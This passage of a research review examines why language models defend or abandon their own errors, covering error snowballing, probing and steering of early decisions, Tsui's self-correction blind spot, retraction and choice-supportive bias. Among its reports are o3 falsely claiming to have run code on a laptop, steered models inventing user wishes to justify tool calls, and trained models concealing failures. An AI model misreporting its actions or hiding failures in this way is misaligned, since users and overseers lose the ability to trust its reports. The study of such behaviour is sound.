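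Reasoning before answering reverses the order of the two factors, giving p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning). The answer can draw on intermediate results, but mistakes in those results also carry over into it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) draws the same contrast for models that choose actions from what they see. An error in reasoning that comes before an action can directly distort the action, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot.

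Today's reasoning models write such steps without being asked, so the original questions are probably much easier for them, but these models can still build on a bad guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b tentatively suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and became more confident in this answer, which was wrong. With more reasoning, wrong answers tended to appear earlier in the text and to recur. This resembles snowballing, but the model was not questioned about the details in a separate session, so it is unknown whether it would have recognized them as false.

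### When the model does not know the truth

A first error may lead to others even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output* using SimpleQA, a set of short questions about mostly obscure facts. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models, including the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B, had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

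Replacing the original error with a different wrong fact worked about as well as correcting it, which suggests that the correction did not work by freeing the models to use what they knew. Among the 97 answers where the model accepted both replacements, 55% were free of later errors after the correct fact and 61% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also answered only 2 of the 111 original questions correctly when Sadi and colleagues asked them afresh.

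Part of the improvement may come from how Sadi and colleagues chose the answers. They picked ones that already had claims built on the first error, so almost any change to the text would probably have reduced the number of errors. They also tested knowledge differently from the snowballing study. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the models could recognize the supporting claims as false, while Sadi and colleagues asked whether the models knew the answer to the original question. A model might not know who won an obscure prize but still know that the person it named had died before the prize was awarded. The experiment by Sadi and colleagues does show that errors can spread from a first mistake without the model suppressing an answer it knows.

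### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

Errors can also spread when the later ones don't support the earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models did this almost perfectly on the first turn but became less accurate as the task went on.

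Sinha and colleagues rewrote a model's earlier replies so that a chosen fraction of them were wrong. At turn 100, they counted a reply as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the fraction of earlier errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long conversations better but were still vulnerable to earlier errors.

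A consistency motive does not explain this result well. A model could stay consistent with its earlier wrong total and still add the next number correctly, and a new mistake does nothing to defend the old one. More likely, the model predicts more mistakes after a record full of them, much as it picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. This explanation fits the content hypothesis, and also a version of the role hypothesis in which the record shows a careless assistant and the model continues to act like one.

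The difficulty of each step seems to matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could keep an explicit counter going, adding only one each time, where the running sum had failed.

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success at the task instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each sum afresh, because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns and the new reasoning did not refer back to the old answers. Deleting the history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Telling those models to check their work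 did not fully solve the problem.

A model that usually solves a problem can still fail it when the context contains wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem with and without wrong answers in the context. For GPT-4.1, the two were barely correlated after two wrong answers in the assistant's turns (0.13, where 1 would mean that the ranking of the problems stayed the same). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73, so the problems it solved most often stayed mostly the same.

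### Answers settled before the reasoning

Written reasoning can prevent early commitment only if the model has not already settled on an answer internally. To check whether it has, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. They often score it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

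Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five small models just before they began to reason. The probes' AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks, but 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The researchers then steered the activations towards the opposite answer. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

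In other cases, the steered model wrote only true statements and then gave a conclusion that did not follow from them. Cox and colleagues added the pattern at every token, including those of the final answer, so some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly. Steering in random directions also changed some answers, though less often. In a reasoning model, Cox and colleagues could partly predict the answer but rarely change it.

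Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool (another program). Probes predicted the decision before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9. The strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

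Two other language models judged how the reasoning had changed. On one of the tests, they agreed in their judgments of 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool it would not otherwise have called. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. When steering stopped it from calling a tool, it mostly hesitated at length and invented nothing. Whether the model invents things may therefore depend on what the new decision requires, since a tool call needs specific settings and a refusal does not.

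These experiments extend the idea of snowballing, because the false support appears before the model has written any answer for it to match. They don't show that the model is defending a decision, though. The added pattern acts on each word as the model writes it, so it could directly make false premises more likely, even if the model hadn't already decided on an answer.

How early a model settles on an answer depends on the task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settled early on easy recall questions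 but developed their answers during the reasoning on hard science questions. When these models wrote that they were reconsidering, probes of their internal activations nearly always showed a large shift too, so the reconsideration was usually real.

Safety decisions can also form early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that probes at the first token of reasoning predicted whether a model would refuse a request, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.95. *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite when a model reasoned before deciding whether to intervene. In that case, a probe added little to what could be predicted from the input text alone, although it could predict the decision almost perfectly in advance when the model answered directly.

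Probes can also mislead, because they may detect the option a model is about to mention, which need not be the one it will choose. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several options, at the token just before it first named a wrong one. A probe identified the option about to appear 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention. This objection applies less to probes placed before any reasoning than to those placed during it, when the model is naming and comparing options.

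### The missing comparison of authors

In the snowballing study, the models supported an answer with false claims, then rejected those claims in a new session. All three hypotheses predict this. Zhang and colleagues write that models produce the false claims "for consistency", but their results don't show which kind of consistency is involved.

Changing the author of the first answer would test the content hypothesis, but that answer always came from the model. Sadi and colleagues changed the first fact but left it in the assistant's turn, and Sinha and colleagues also planted their errors in the assistant's replies. *Pigeonholing* includes errors from both speakers, but it compares one user error with two or more assistant errors, so the number of errors changes along with the author.

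Some evidence suggests that false text from another speaker can start a similar chain. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses conversations in which the user asks a question that assumes something false about an image. Models tend to go along with the conversation even though they could check the image, and their later answers build on the false premise. This suggests that the first mistake doesn't have to be the model's own, but it doesn't show whether a model would defend its own mistake more strongly.

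The original example could easily be adapted to test the content hypothesis. In one version, the user would write that 9677 is not prime and ask the model to explain why. In the other, the same sentence would appear in the assistant's turn, and the user would then make the same request. If the model gave false factors more often in the second version, the hypothesis would be incomplete. Experiments on self-correction and prefilled answers come closer to this comparison.

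## Errors corrected in a user's text but left standing in the model's own

If a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, a model will usually reply that it is 2. If the user only asks the question, and an experimenter writes "The answer is 3." in the assistant's turn, the same model may end its reply there. Tsui (2025) made this comparison with about 2,000 errors in *Self-Correction Bench*. Unlike the snowballing study, this one varied who appeared to have made the mistake.

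### The blind-spot rate

Tsui used three sets of errors. The easiest has 286 questions that need no reasoning, such as which letter comes after A, each with a wrong answer. For the next set, GPT-4.1 put one mistake into the worked solution to each of 1,313 school mathematics problems. The last has 448 attempts at harder problems, containing mistakes that language models really made. Each error appeared either in the user's message, to which the model replied, or in the assistant's turn, which the model continued. Tsui then counted how often the model reached the correct answer and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

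1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message).

On the school mathematics problems, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer 65.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 1.9% of the time when it was the model's own. The blind spot is one minus the ratio of the second rate to the first, which is 97.1% here. A model that corrected both kinds of error equally often would score zero.

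The blind spot is a ratio, so it doesn't show how good the model is at the task. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 18.1% of the user's errors and 2.0% of its own. That gives a blind spot of 88.9%, although the model probably failed mostly because it couldn't solve the problems.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 open-weight models that did not reason before answering. The models varied widely, even on the trivial questions, where Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4% of the errors in its own turn and Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6%. Tsui also tested two closed models that accept prefills, and found blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the user's errors but 42.7% of its own. It corrected more of its own errors in school mathematics (65.5%), so the difficulty of spotting the error cannot have been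 the main obstacle. Sonnet 4 may have corrected fewer on the trivial questions because a one-line answer looks more finished than a worked solution.

One weakness of the comparison is that the markup changes both the speaker and the position of the error. The model has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in the assistant's turn, the reply already contains an answer and stopping is a natural next step. Tsui therefore claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

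All these errors were also off-policy. To test models on their own mistakes, Tsui collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models then reached the correct answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors a model could have caught, though some of the successes may be lucky second attempts. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook fixable mistakes in ordinary use.

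Real mistakes may also be harder to fix than planted ones, especially in strong models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that a strong model makes few shallow errors.

### Changing the label but not the position

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in position. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then sent a user message asking the model to audit its reasoning in a new reply. In some versions, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool output or a memory block entry.

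Researchers tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one way of repeating an incorrect claim significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected it, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 93.3% of puzzles when a user's message repeated it.

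Repetition alone explains little of this, since repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised its correction rate in mathematics by only 6.7 points. Setting the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no source raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%, and the memory label raised it to 70.0%. So part of the gain comes from making the claim easier to single out, but the label also has an effect of its own, which the simplest content hypothesis does not predict.

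Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the claim and rejected it. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and changing the label made little difference to their final answers. The researchers conclude that the models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have not learned to treat it as something separate that they can reject. This fits less well with another of their results, in which the model used the error and didn't just fail to mention it. On problems it normally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from elsewhere.

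*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) also reports that a model rejects answers supplied by the experimenters far more often than its own. That comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of authorship, because a model's own answers are the ones it already found most plausible.

### The effect of "Wait"

Tsui noticed that reasoning models often write "Wait" when they continue from an error in their own turn. Adding "Wait" after the error in non-reasoning models' turns cut their average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the correct answer.

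| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Conditioning can explain why one word has such a large effect. In ordinary writing, "Wait" after a statement usually introduces second thoughts, so it makes a correction a likely continuation. The model may have been able to write the correction all along but unlikely to start it:

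p(correction) = p(marker) × p(correction | marker) + p(no marker) × p(correction | no marker).

Suppose a model writes a word like "Wait" after 5% of its errors. It corrects 80% of the errors followed by such a word and 5% of the others, so overall it corrects 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9%, of its errors. If an experimenter adds the word after every error, the rate rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model that is able to correct most of its errors may still correct few of them.

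Adding "Wait" does not necessarily make a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so a model that doubted everything would have done well. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) also tested the effect of doubt on correct steps. Four open-weight models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%.

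Theron then replaced the stated confidence with 10% or 95% and let the models continue. The correction rate was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher with 10% than with 95%. But when Theron inserted doubt after correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points. The models responded to the suggestion of an error even when there was none. "Wait" probably does similar harm when the answer is right, although Theron inserted confidence ratings, not that word.

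Chen and colleagues consider "Wait" incidental because putting it before the repeated claim had no additional effect in their experiments. But they put it in a user's message, where presenting the claim as the user's was already prompting corrections. Their result therefore does not show what the word does in the assistant's turn.

Tsui looked for a connection between the two effects inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui averaged the difference between a model's activations when the error was its own and when it was the user's, which gave a pattern that represents the change of role. Subtracting this pattern at the last token of the error raised Llama's accuracy in school mathematics from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this pattern, so it seems to prompt corrections without making the model represent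 its own text as somebody else's.

### Few corrections in the training text

Tsui proposes that models seldom correct themselves because their training data contains few examples of an assistant doing so. In five datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contained none of seven words or phrases that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "No" and "Hold on". At least 95% of the examples contained no more than one. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median was 30 in one and 170 in the other, though a smaller collection had a median of zero.

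These counts are a rough measure because the list includes "But" and "However", which often have nothing to do with correcting an error, and because reasoning texts are longer and so contain more of every word. Better evidence comes from changing the training. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76.0%. In school mathematics, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples were about other subjects, so the model had probably learned to correct itself rather than learned more mathematics. It also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which accounts for a small part of the fall in the blind spot.

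Reasoning models, which are usually trained partly by reinforcement learning, had little or no blind spot. In this training, the model tries many solutions and those that reach a correct answer are reinforced, so a solution that goes wrong and then recovers can still be rewarded. When its own turn contained an error, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the correct answer 90.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers directly, did so 56.7% of the time, or 90.2% when "Wait" was added.

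Qwen3-14B recovered from 84.3% of the errors with reasoning on and 11.7% with it off, although the weights were the same. Any motive the model may have to defend its answers must therefore depend heavily on whether reasoning is on.

Learning from text that contains corrections may be enough to shrink the blind spot, without reinforcement learning. Tsui also tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the models they came from.

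More recent studies mostly agree that reasoning models recover from errors better than ordinary models do. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the inserted claim in every trial that Chen and colleagues ran, however the claim was labeled. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such models often give the correct final answer even after an inserted error has corrupted their written reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of their failures on competition mathematics problems, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a test of logical reading, however, the ordinary models recovered more often.

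A model can fix an error without admitting it, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reliably teach a model to admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small model that already tended to report its failures. The task was to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target. The resulting models solved 34.0% to 49.0% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged more widely, from 25.7% to 90.3%. Half of the models admitted failure more often than before this training, and half less often.

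Tiny rounding differences in the training calculations changed the outcome. Feng and colleagues could also make admissions more frequent by inserting the paragraph break that preceded them in the training examples. Adding a notice that the answer had failed a check did not make the models admit failure more consistently. A strong motive to conceal failures would not easily explain why the models admitted them more often after a blank line.

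### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's activations and ask whether it fades or grows as the model writes. A grid of numbers called a *Jacobian*, J, describes how a small change in the activations at one step alters them at the next. Multiplying the grids for all T steps gives the effect over the whole passage:

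F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T.

The *spectral radius* of F, written ρ, is roughly the factor by which a disturbance would grow with each application of F, once F had been applied many times. With ρ = 0.8, the disturbance would eventually shrink by 20% each time, and with ρ = 1.3 it would grow by 30%. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They argue that an error that does not fade distorts the predictions the model would need to detect it.

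The theorem assumes that no step amplifies a disturbance without limit, that one direction of growth dominates, and that each step adds its result to the activations from the step before. Petrova and Vejsiu say that every transformer meets the last condition. But in a transformer, these additions run from layer to layer while the network processes a single token. Information passes between tokens through *attention*, which lets the network draw on earlier parts of the context.

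The proof also assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations and the user's error as a fixed token in the prompt. But both errors are tokens once they are in the context, and in Tsui's experiment the experimenter inserted both.

The explanation of "Wait" has a further problem. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a word prompts a correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes exceeds

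(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

They estimate this size at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026. But their main theorem implies no blind spot to remove at ρ = 0.95. For Llama-3-8B, they estimate ρ at 1.31, which makes the threshold negative, so any word should work. They acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more.

Petrova and Vejsiu tested their account on four language models and several image and video generators. The two language models with ρ above 1 had blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5%, and the two with ρ below 1 had blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4%. Their account predicts this pattern, but so does Tsui's explanation, because the second pair are also reasoning models. The figures are also inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu give 64.5% as the uncorrected rate across the four models, but that is Tsui's average for 14 models,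 and the four models' individual rates average about 36%. Their account gives little reason to look beyond the training data.

### Retracting an answer

In Tsui's main tests, the model had not chosen the wrong answer, but Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, mostly used wrong answers that the tested model had produced itself. They studied *retraction*, which they define as immediately acknowledging that an answer is wrong, whether or not a correct one follows.

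Yang and Jia built a separate dataset for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some questions asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. Others asked for a child of a named parent, which is hard for models trained mostly on text that states the relationship the other way round. Yang and Jia then questioned each model separately about each of its answers. If it had named Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, they asked where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these questions contradicted it, so each model could supply the facts needed to reject every wrong answer in its dataset.

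Yang and Jia then put the answer back in the assistant's turn and let the model continue. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 11.2%, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53.0%. On the questions about parents, the three smaller models retracted 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

The wording of the question strongly affected how often Llama-3.1-8B retracted its wrong answers. The rate was 46.1% when the question began "Can you name" and 5.8% when it ended "Just name one", perhaps because the model treated that ending as a request to say nothing more.

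To find out how a model internally assessed its answer, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 unrelated examples to tell right answers from wrong ones, using the activations just after the answer. They call the probe's output the model's *belief* that the answer is correct. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at identifying the wrong ones but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. In most cases where a model let a wrong answer stand, its activations resembled those that follow a correct answer. Ordinary uncertainty, such as giving different answers when asked repeatedly, predicted almost nothing.

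Yang and Jia next used activation steering to change the belief. They took the average difference between activations after correct and incorrect answers to the unrelated questions, and added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, while steering towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. The belief therefore influences retraction, but this steering does not improve the model's judgment, since about half of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B retracted on the birthplace questions had been right.

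The belief seems to act in two ways, one of which is by influencing whether the model stops after answering. Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the birthplace questions. Steering it towards believing the answer was incorrect reduced this to 0.2%, and the model went on to add details, such as the person's real birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, which forced the model to continue, raised its retraction rate from 25.8% to 57.4%, but the same change did not help on the questions about parents. Some of the effect of "Wait" may also come from making the model continue.

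The other way is through attention. Attention *weights* determine how much the network draws on each earlier token, and *value vectors* carry the information it takes from them. Yang and Jia copied one or the other from a steered run into an unsteered one, with "is" added in both. Copying the weights raised Llama's retraction rate on the birthplace questions from 57.4% to only 59.4%. Copying the value vectors raised it to 97.8%, about as high as full steering. Steering mainly changed the information the network took from the answer, and had less effect on how much attention the answer received.

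Training can make a model's beliefs about its own answers more accurate. Yang and Jia trained Llama-3.1-8B to say after each answer whether it was correct. The model then rejected 84.5% of its wrong answers to new birthplace questions, and the original probe separated its right answers from its wrong ones more accurately than before.

### Belief, habit or motive

If a model internally treats its wrong answer as correct, no motive is needed to explain why it leaves the error uncorrected. It may not be using the knowledge that contradicts the answer. For example, a model retrieves Hillary Clinton's birthplace when asked for it, but may not when her name comes at the end of an answer it has already finished.

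This does not rule out every motive, because in Festinger's theory people reduce dissonance by changing what they believe. A model could in principle come to treat an answer as correct because it had given that answer. Yang and Jia probed the model's belief only when the answer was in the assistant's turn, so their results cannot rule this out. Applying the same probe to the same answer in a user's message would help, because if the model also treated the answer as correct there, having given it could not be the reason.

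False belief is also a less natural explanation for Tsui's trivial errors. Models that correct a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3 presumably don't believe it themselves, though nobody has applied Yang and Jia's probe to these cases. A habit of ending the reply after an answer, together with the shortage of self-corrections in training text, may be enough to explain why models leave these errors uncorrected. This explanation is a form of the role hypothesis, since the habit belongs to the assistant's turn.

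When "Wait" was added after the error, the models gave the correct answer in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with a strong motive to defend an answer. The word gives the model no new evidence and no excuse for the error, and it leaves the error in the assistant's turn. A model with that motive could have continued "Wait, let me confirm that" and repeated the answer.

These results count against a strong attachment to the original answer, but not against a more general tendency to stay consistent with whatever the assistant appears to have said last. "Wait" is also part of the assistant's turn, and it would be inconsistent to say it and then not reconsider. The same applies to the low confidence ratings that Theron inserted.

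## Doubling down on an answer or giving it up under objection

When a user objects to an answer, models sometimes defend it and sometimes give it up. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running any. When users asked about this, o3 added details, claiming in one conversation that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and then copied the numbers into its answer. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user looking for film times that the year was still 2022, and called the user rude for disagreeing.

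Transluce suggested that these inventions arose partly because the software removed o3's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, o3 could no longer see that reasoning, only a transcript in which the assistant claimed to have run code. Someone who had really run the code could name the computer, so naming one is a natural continuation. A motive to defend the claim could produce the same reply, but the content and role hypotheses also predict it.

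Other models have given up correct answers. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, had ChatGPT solve reasoning problems and then argued for a wrong solution. ChatGPT abandoned many of its correct answers, often in response to absurd arguments. An explanation of why models double down therefore also has to allow for cases where they give in easily.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

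An experimenter can delete a model's answer from its context, whereas people can't forget their answers on request. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used this to look for *choice-supportive bias*, the tendency to become more confident in an option because one has already chosen it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They then asked it for a final answer. In half of the trials, Gemma could see its first answer in the assistant's turn, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

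The second prompt also described another language model that had supposedly answered the same question. This adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, opposed it, or had its own answer replaced by "xx". The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as one of six values from 50% to 100%. The adviser was invented, so the researchers could combine these conditions freely, which produced 36 versions of each question (2 × 3 × 6).

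Across all versions, Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

A model that cannot see its first answer answers the question again. Its second answer may differ because tokens are sampled at random or because the prompt has changed slightly, but this is not a change of mind in the usual sense. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure how often the answer changes for these reasons, so they provide a baseline for the other trials.

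Kumaran and colleagues also measured Gemma's confidence, using the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. On a scale from 0 to 1, seeing the first answer raised Gemma's final confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

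The pattern extended beyond questions about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers to four-option factual questions. Its inputs were Gemma's initial confidence, the advice Gemma received, and whether Gemma could see its first answer. This statistical model also closely predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on school mathematics problems.

### Three controls

Gemma might have kept its visible answers because it copied them without rereading the question. To check this, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even one of two two-digit numbers, and in some trials replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own visible answers. This rules out the crudest form of the content hypothesis, in which the model repeats whatever answer is there. Gemma may still have copied answers on harder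 questions, where it could not easily detect errors.

The bias might also arise because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights, since the visible answer was in the context but Gemma had to recall the latitudes from training. The second control tested this by listing 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, which put the facts in the context too. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. A general preference for context over stored knowledge therefore cannot explain the bias. A preference for recent or easily read text still could, because the answer was one letter near the end of the prompt, while the relevant latitudes were in a long list.

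The third control comes closest to the fair comparison described earlier, in which only the attribution changes. The researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared: the answer changed in 33.2% of trials when the first answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This counts strongly against the simplest content hypothesis.

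Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. The controls do not show that Gemma has such a drive, because the role hypothesis also predicts an authorship effect.

They also discuss an explanation that doesn't involve a drive. In some theories of human confidence, people treat their own choices as evidence about the information that led to them. A person who remembers choosing 16.8 may infer that they had a good reason. This is close to Bem's self-perception theory, and a model could draw a similar inference from its transcript. The third control complicates this explanation, because an answer from a similar model should be about equally good evidence. Gemma could use another model's opinion, since agreeing advice nearly eliminated changes to its hidden answers. But that advice came with a stated accuracy, and Gemma may have found it harder to judge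 the value of an answer credited to an unspecified model.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) reports that choice-supportive bias grew when agents perceived themselves as being in control, and that larger models may have less of it. The effect of perceived control resembles the textbook effect of free choice in people, which models could have learned from written accounts.

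### Overreaction to contradiction

If Gemma had simply been defending itself, it should have discounted advice that it was wrong. To see whether it did, Kumaran and colleagues compared its final confidence with the value given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let c be the confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, confidence in the first answer should become

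c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

The top line is the probability that the first answer is right and the adviser wrong. The bottom line adds the probability of the reverse. With confidence of 0.75 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the calculation is

(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56.

The first answer is now less certain but still the better bet, so an ideal reasoner would keep it.

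When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. If that ratio held in this example, confidence would fall by about 0.48 instead of 0.19, to 0.27, and Gemma would switch answers. Agreeing advice raised confidence by 1.095 times the prescribed amount, which is nearly right.

A ratio can become very large when the prescribed change is tiny, so the average of 2.58 may exaggerate the overreaction. Subtracting the ideal value from Gemma's final confidence avoids this problem. The table gives the average differences, where a positive number means too much confidence in the first answer.

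| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Gemma's confidence was almost ideal when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, but far too low when an adviser disagreed with the hidden answer. Seeing the answer biases confidence upward, so the two biases nearly cancel when the answer is visible and the adviser disagrees. Ordinary conversations resemble this last case because the model can usually see the answer that the user is disputing.

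When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more readily than Bayes' rule warrants. Under that rule, a model should switch only if the opposing adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its answer, so an adviser with 70% accuracy should overturn only answers held with confidence below 0.70. With that adviser, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above about 0.96. The switching point was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy, and 0.77 even when the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, no better than a coin toss.

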